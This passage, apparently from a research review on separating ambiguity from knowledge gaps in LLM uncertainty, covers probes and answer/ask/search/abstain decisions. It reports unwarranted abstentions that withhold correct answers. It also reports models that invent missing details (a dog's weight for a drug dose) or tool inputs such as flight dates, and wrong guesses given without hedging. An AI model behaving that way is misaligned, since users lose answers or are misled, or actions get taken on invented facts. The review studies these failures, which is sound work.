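The procedure for semantic entropy probes would need only a few changes. A second model would write clarifications of the original question, the target model would answer each one several times, and the formula would give two numbers, one for ambiguity and one for the remaining variation. Two linear regressions would then learn to predict these numbers from the same hidden state. That hidden state would still come from the original question, because a deployed probe would not have the clarifications.

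Both halves of this idea have precedents. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) trains a probe in the style of Kossen and colleagues on a different sampled score, used as either a binary or a continuous label. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains single-pass text classifiers to imitate slower models that use sampling or ensembles, and some of these classifiers can estimate epistemic uncertainty separately.

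Most of the computation would happen before deployment. With 2,000 questions, five clarifications per question and ten answers per clarification, the model would have to generate 100,000 answers, five times as many as for semantic entropy labels. Using ten clarifications per question, the limit that Walha and colleagues set, would double that number. Running four models to measure their disagreement would multiply the total by four. Sorting the answers by meaning would also take longer. Once trained, the probe would need only one pass through the model and two weighted sums.

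The regressions would average out much of the random noise in the labels, but not errors that depend on the type of question. If the clarifying model misses readings mainly for obscure subjects, the probe will learn that questions about obscure subjects are clear. If guessing inflates the ambiguity score, as in the example with ten towns, the probe will learn to treat signs of ignorance as signs of ambiguity. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, under every clarification, the labels for both outputs will be zero. The second output would still fail to distinguish the *Frozen* question from the birthplace question, because both have the same label.

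Better labels could fix some of this. AmbigQA's annotators wrote clarifications for its ambiguous questions, so a researcher could use those, which don't depend on what a model knows. A third label could come from asking the target model several times to list all the correct answers. *MAQA*'s results suggest that when answers to the original question vary, a stable list would point to a question with several correct answers, and an unstable list to a knowledge gap. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

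Even a successful probe might not detect ambiguity better than existing ones. A probe that exactly reproduced the labels made with GPT-4's clarifications would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on AmbigQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues reached 0.73 with a probe trained directly on the annotators' judgements, though with a different target model. The advantage of decomposed labels would be that the probe could also estimate model ignorance, and that new questions could be labelled without annotators.

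### The closest existing work

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a language model's hidden states to predict both parts of a clarification split. Existing hidden-state probes, including Liu and colleagues' medical ambiguity probe and Tomov and colleagues' epistemic probes, usually have one output.

*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) produces separate aleatoric and epistemic scores from the hidden states of a single response. The method imitates repeated sampling by mixing the states of several late layers in random proportions and comparing the resulting predictions. This avoids generating extra answers, but the mixtures all come from one run on one wording of the question, so they contain no answers to alternative readings.

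Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) come closest to a two-output probe in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. They attach two small networks to DistilBERT, a compact text encoder whose weights stay fixed. One network learns to predict how much the correct labels vary, for example because human annotators disagree, and the other learns to predict the system's own errors. The two networks share no trainable weights, and neither affects the other's training.

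On the multi-answer questions of MAQA*, the two outputs were almost uncorrelated (0.07), while the correlation for semantic entropy was 0.82. The ambiguity output correlated at 0.45 with the entropy of the true answer distribution, compared with 0.22 for semantic entropy. The system also predicted errors better on highly ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.52.

These results are encouraging but don't show whether the approach would work for a chatbot. The errors come from a small classifier built on DistilBERT, so the second output doesn't measure what a large language model knows. A low correlation is weak evidence of a correct split, particularly since training penalized correlated outputs. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it used the true answer distributions of MAQA* as training labels or only for testing, which makes the 0.45 hard to interpret. In a related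 paper, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric output followed human disagreement only on datasets that had labels for it.

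## What the confusion does to decisions to answer, ask or abstain

A system that acts on uncertainty scores has to choose whether to answer, ask the user a question, look something up or say that it does not know. The best choice depends on why the model's answers vary, which a single score does not show.

### Matching the response to the cause

A multi-answer question calls for an answer, an underspecified one for a clarification and a knowledge gap for a search. If an underspecified question has only a few readings, the system can also answer each of them, for example by giving the end dates of both *Office* series. A system that treats every high score in the same way will get some of these cases wrong:

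| Cause | Best response | Effect of always declining | Effect of always asking | Effect of always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers that the model knows | Give one or list them | Withholds a correct answer | Requests a detail that does not exist | Takes longer to reach the same answers |
| Missing detail | Ask, or answer each reading | Leaves the user unaware of the gap | Obtains the detail | Finds facts about each reading, but not which one the user meant |
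| Missing knowledge | Search, then decline if that fails | Avoids an error but gives no answer | Asks the user for help they cannot give | Usually supplies the fact |

*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes another cause of uncertainty, limited ability, where the model has the right documents but cannot work out the answer from them. In that case, longer reasoning or a larger model may help.

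*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) also recommends longer reasoning when the training data contains competing facts. The data includes the names of several Chelsea head coaches, each correct at some time, and a model can reason about which is the most recent. It may include almost nothing about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a much smaller club, so the model should search for that answer. Reasoning can identify Chelsea's current coach only until the club next changes its coach. The paper's proposed ambiguity score, the entropy of the competing answers in the training data, would also be high for the *Frozen* question, where longer reasoning has no conflict to resolve.

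### A worked example

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and abstains whenever a semantic entropy probe gives a high score. The model can correctly answer 700 clear questions but not another 150. The remaining 150 each have several correct answers, which the model can produce. These numbers are invented.

| Type of question | Number | Share with a high score | Abstentions, probe alone | Abstentions, probe and ambiguity detector |
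|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, known | 700 | 5% | 35 | 31.5 |
| Clear, unknown | 150 | 80% | 120 | 108 |
| Several answers, known | 150 | 80% | 120 | 24 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | **275** | **163.5** |
| **Share of abstentions that are warranted** | | | **44%** | **66%** |

With the probe alone, more than half of the abstentions withhold a correct answer the model could have given. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because unwarranted abstentions will be at least as common as warranted ones as long as the probe flags unknown questions and multi-answer questions at the same rate.

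The last column adds a detector that checks each flagged question and lets the system answer if the question seems to have several correct answers. It identifies 80% of the multi-answer questions but also wrongly lets the system answer 10% of the others. The system now answers 12 more questions without knowing the answer, on top of the 30 that the probe missed, but users also get about 100 more correct answers. The detector is worth adding if a wrong answer does less harm than about eight unnecessary refusals, which may be true for film trivia but not for drug doses.

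A detector this good would have an AUROC of about 0.93, assuming its scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. Probes reached only about 0.73 on AmbigQA questions in their original wording, and the AmbigQA labels mostly concern missing details. With an AUROC of 0.73, the detector would catch 34% of the multi-answer questions at the same rate of false releases. About 49% of the abstentions would be warranted, and the system would gain fewer than four correct answers for each additional wrong one.

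The benefit also depends on how often users ask multi-answer questions. If there were only 30 of them and 820 clear questions that the model could answer, 65% of the probe's abstentions would be warranted without any detector. Adding the better detector would then produce only 23 more correct answers, along with 12 more wrong ones.

A detector that checks only flagged questions will miss many underspecified ones, because models often settle on one reading and the questions get low uncertainty scores. Suppose instead that 100 underspecified questions are added to the 1,000, and a detector for missing details checks them all, with the same 80% and 10% rates. The system would ask 180 clarifying questions, 100 of them to users who had left nothing out.

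### How much ambiguity labels improve error prediction

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether information about ambiguity helps predict which answers are wrong. Their baseline is a small neural network that estimates the risk of error from one uncertainty measure, such as semantic entropy, or from all six they tested. They added information about ambiguity to this baseline in two ways. One method, called gated experts, trains separate networks for ambiguous and clear questions, so the same entropy can lead to different risk estimates. The other keeps a single network and adds a penalty for ambiguity when ranking answers for rejection.

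Each method has one version that uses the dataset's ambiguity labels and another that uses predictions from a separate ambiguity model. The dataset's labels, called "true" here, come from human annotators for AmbigQA but from a Qwen model for TriviaQA. The table shows the PRR for answers from Qwen3-14B.

| Questions and uncertainty measure | Baseline | Gated, true labels | Gated, predicted | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, predicted |
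|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.446 | 0.508 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 | 0.671 | 0.761 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 | 0.197 | 0.569 |

All the gains above 0.10 (ten PRR points) in this table come from predicted labels. On TriviaQA, predicted labels raised the PRR of semantic entropy by 0.12, while true labels raised it by 0.03. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is a more useful signal than a yes-or-no label.

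That may be part of the explanation, but the ambiguity model also has information that the error predictor lacks. Its inputs are uncertainty scores computed from ten sampled answers and, as the paper's description of the features suggests, hidden states. When the error predictor receives only semantic entropy, the ambiguity prediction can therefore pass on information from the other measures. The results for iterative prompting support this explanation, because true labels did not help while predicted labels nearly tripled the PRR. When the error predictor already had all six measures, no version gained more than 0.03.

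Results within each group of questions also fit this explanation. For semantic entropy on AmbigQA, true labels left the PRR at about 0.54 among clear questions and 0.30 among ambiguous ones, so they helped only by adjusting the two groups' risk estimates relative to each other. With the penalty method, predicted labels raised the PRR within both groups, to 0.59 and 0.37. The predictions must have contained information that the true labels lack, either finer degrees of ambiguity or other signs of error.

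The gain from true labels, at most 0.05 for semantic entropy on AmbigQA, is therefore a better estimate of what knowing about ambiguity contributes. That gain does not appear for every model. With a version of Qwen3-14B trained to give more varied answers, the gated networks changed the PRR from 0.545 to 0.552 with true labels and to 0.542 with predicted ones. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores, so the scores may be higher than they would be on new questions.

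On 100 yes-or-no questions, most of them with conflicting evidence, true labels raised the PRR of the six measures from 0.50 to 0.97. The increase was this large because both "yes" and "no" count as correct when the evidence conflicts, so any answer to a question with that label is correct. On AmbigQA, by contrast, models were less accurate on ambiguous questions, even though the answer to any valid reading counted as correct. Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower the risk of error, depending on the questions and the grading.

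The ambiguity model relies on sampled answers, so the system as tested is slower than a single-pass probe. A faster version could give the gated networks one score from a semantic entropy probe and another from an ambiguity probe. No published study seems to have tested that combination.

### Whether models ask when they should

A system might not need a separate detector if the model recognised ambiguous questions and asked about them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with ten older models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the models classified 55% to 80% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous. When simply asked for an answer, the models rarely asked clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear ones. Each of the six OpenAI models asked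 on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it, probably because training rewards direct answers. Their figures suggest the recognition is also weak. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 70% and 68%. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about most of the clear questions too.

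Models also attribute their uncertainty to the question too often when they have to choose a cause. Liu and colleagues had six models decide whether to search for documents, ask the user or reason step by step. The best model chose correctly 55% of the time, while always asking the user would have been correct 38% of the time. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents. In one example, the user wants a yoga class in New York, but the model has a document about classes in London and may ask whether the user meant London.

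Newer models ask more often when a question is obviously missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 questions in two versions, one complete and one that didn't name the person or thing it asked about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and 1.7% of the complete ones. Each model's rate on the incomplete questions was between 32% and 36%.

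This is far higher than in the triplet study, where models almost never asked. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, since the triplet study's prompt required a bare answer, while Sadi and colleagues only asked the models to be accurate and concise. AmbigQA's questions usually look complete, which may help explain the low rates in *Knowing but Not Showing*.

When the five newer models answered an incomplete question, only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39% to 52% when the reference was missing, but wrong answers contained phrases such as "I think" or "might" only slightly more often (27% for incomplete questions and 22% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance). A user therefore cannot rely on the wording to recognise a guess.

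*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of cases, with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as written. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog but leaves out its weight. Larger Llama models did barely better than smaller ones. Two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and they often invented the missing information. Uncertainty appeared more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped without making the models much more likely to abstain on answerable questions.

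The benchmark counts caveats, requests for details and some partial answers as abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that better training rewards can increase abstention, but its judging prompt also accepts an answer to each possible reading. A flat refusal, a clarifying question and a reply with both *Office* dates would all count as successes. These scores therefore measure how often a model avoids a single unqualified answer, but not whether it chose the most useful alternative.

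Making a model more cautious does not by itself improve its decisions about when to answer, ask or abstain. In the steering experiments by Itai and colleagues, adding the ambiguity or missing-knowledge direction also increased abstention on questions that the model should have answered. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Training can work better than steering or prompting. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including fully specified instructions.

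Good clarifying questions can improve results. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), one round of clarification raised the success rate on underspecified coding tasks from 36.4% to 46.8%, and about four rounds raised it to 51.3%. The questions came from differences between the model's own solutions, so a mistaken assumption shared by every solution would not prompt a question. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as the number of questions grew, performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell, and users had more work to do.

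Failing to ask can be more serious when a model acts on a user's behalf. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing inputs for their tools instead of asking for them. A user can easily correct an invented date in a chatbot's answer, but an agent might book a flight using one.

### When one score may be enough

Some systems may not need to know the cause of a high score. If every high-scoring question goes to a search tool, a false alarm on the *Frozen* question delays the answer slightly but does not withhold it. Dey and colleagues used semantic entropy alone to decide when Llama-2-7B should search before answering questions from Natural Questions. Their system did 5.9% better than the model without search and 3.3% better than a system that always searched. They also propose separate probes for missing knowledge and for competing answers, but do not test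 whether two scores would work better than one.

Search helps less when the user has left something out. In Su and Cardie's experiments, retrieved passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The passages also made clarifying questions rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without passages and on 0.3% with them. A relevant passage may make a question look answerable even when the passage supports only one of several readings. Underspecified questions with low uncertainty scores would not trigger a search.

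*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method with two thresholds. The system answers directly if its estimated risk is low. Otherwise it searches, estimates the risk again, and abstains if the risk is still too high. This works well for the birthplace question, because a useful document should make the answers agree. On the *Frozen* question, the answers may still vary after the search, in which case a system that estimates risk from semantic entropy would abstain unnecessarily.

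Asking first has a similar problem, because the system can use the change in uncertainty to help identify the cause only after questioning a user who may have nothing to add. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced uncertainty most when ambiguity was the cause and least when knowledge was missing, where the average score fell only from 1.91 to 1.50. *CLAIM* relies partly on disagreement among several language models to decide when to ask. Models guessing at an obscure birthplace would also disagree, so *CLAIM*'s separate check for missing information would have to prevent a pointless question.

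One score is enough if a reviewer has time to check every flagged question. In the worked example, the probe sends 275 questions to review. If the reviewer could check only 150 of them, chosen at random, about 65 would be questions the model cannot answer. Using the ambiguity detector would raise that number to about 99. For ambiguous questions, the reviewer would still need to ask the user what they meant, such as which series of *The Office*.

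In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a single response to uncertainty with a choice between responses, testing agents on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Their system applies the idea of clarification ensembling to the agent's next action. If different interpretations of the user's goal lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If uncertainty remains within each interpretation, it checks records and policies. Otherwise it acts.

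The agent completed 17.4% of the tasks without this system, averaged over the two settings. It completed 25.2% when it could only ask, 22.9% when it could only check, and 28.2% when it could do either. The three-point advantage over asking alone could easily be due to chance with so few tasks, but choosing between the two also scored higher on a second benchmark, with 29.0% against 24.8% for asking alone and 26.3% for checking alone.

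Their analysis of 19,022 steps in such tasks also gives some support for searching by default. In 89% of the steps, the relevant information concerned records, rules or other facts outside the user's mind. But on the shop tasks, the agent that could only check completed 15.7%, slightly fewer than the agent without either option. The rule for choosing a response has the same weakness as clarification ensembling on multi-answer questions. If two flights suit the user equally well, the system may keep checking records when it could book either one.
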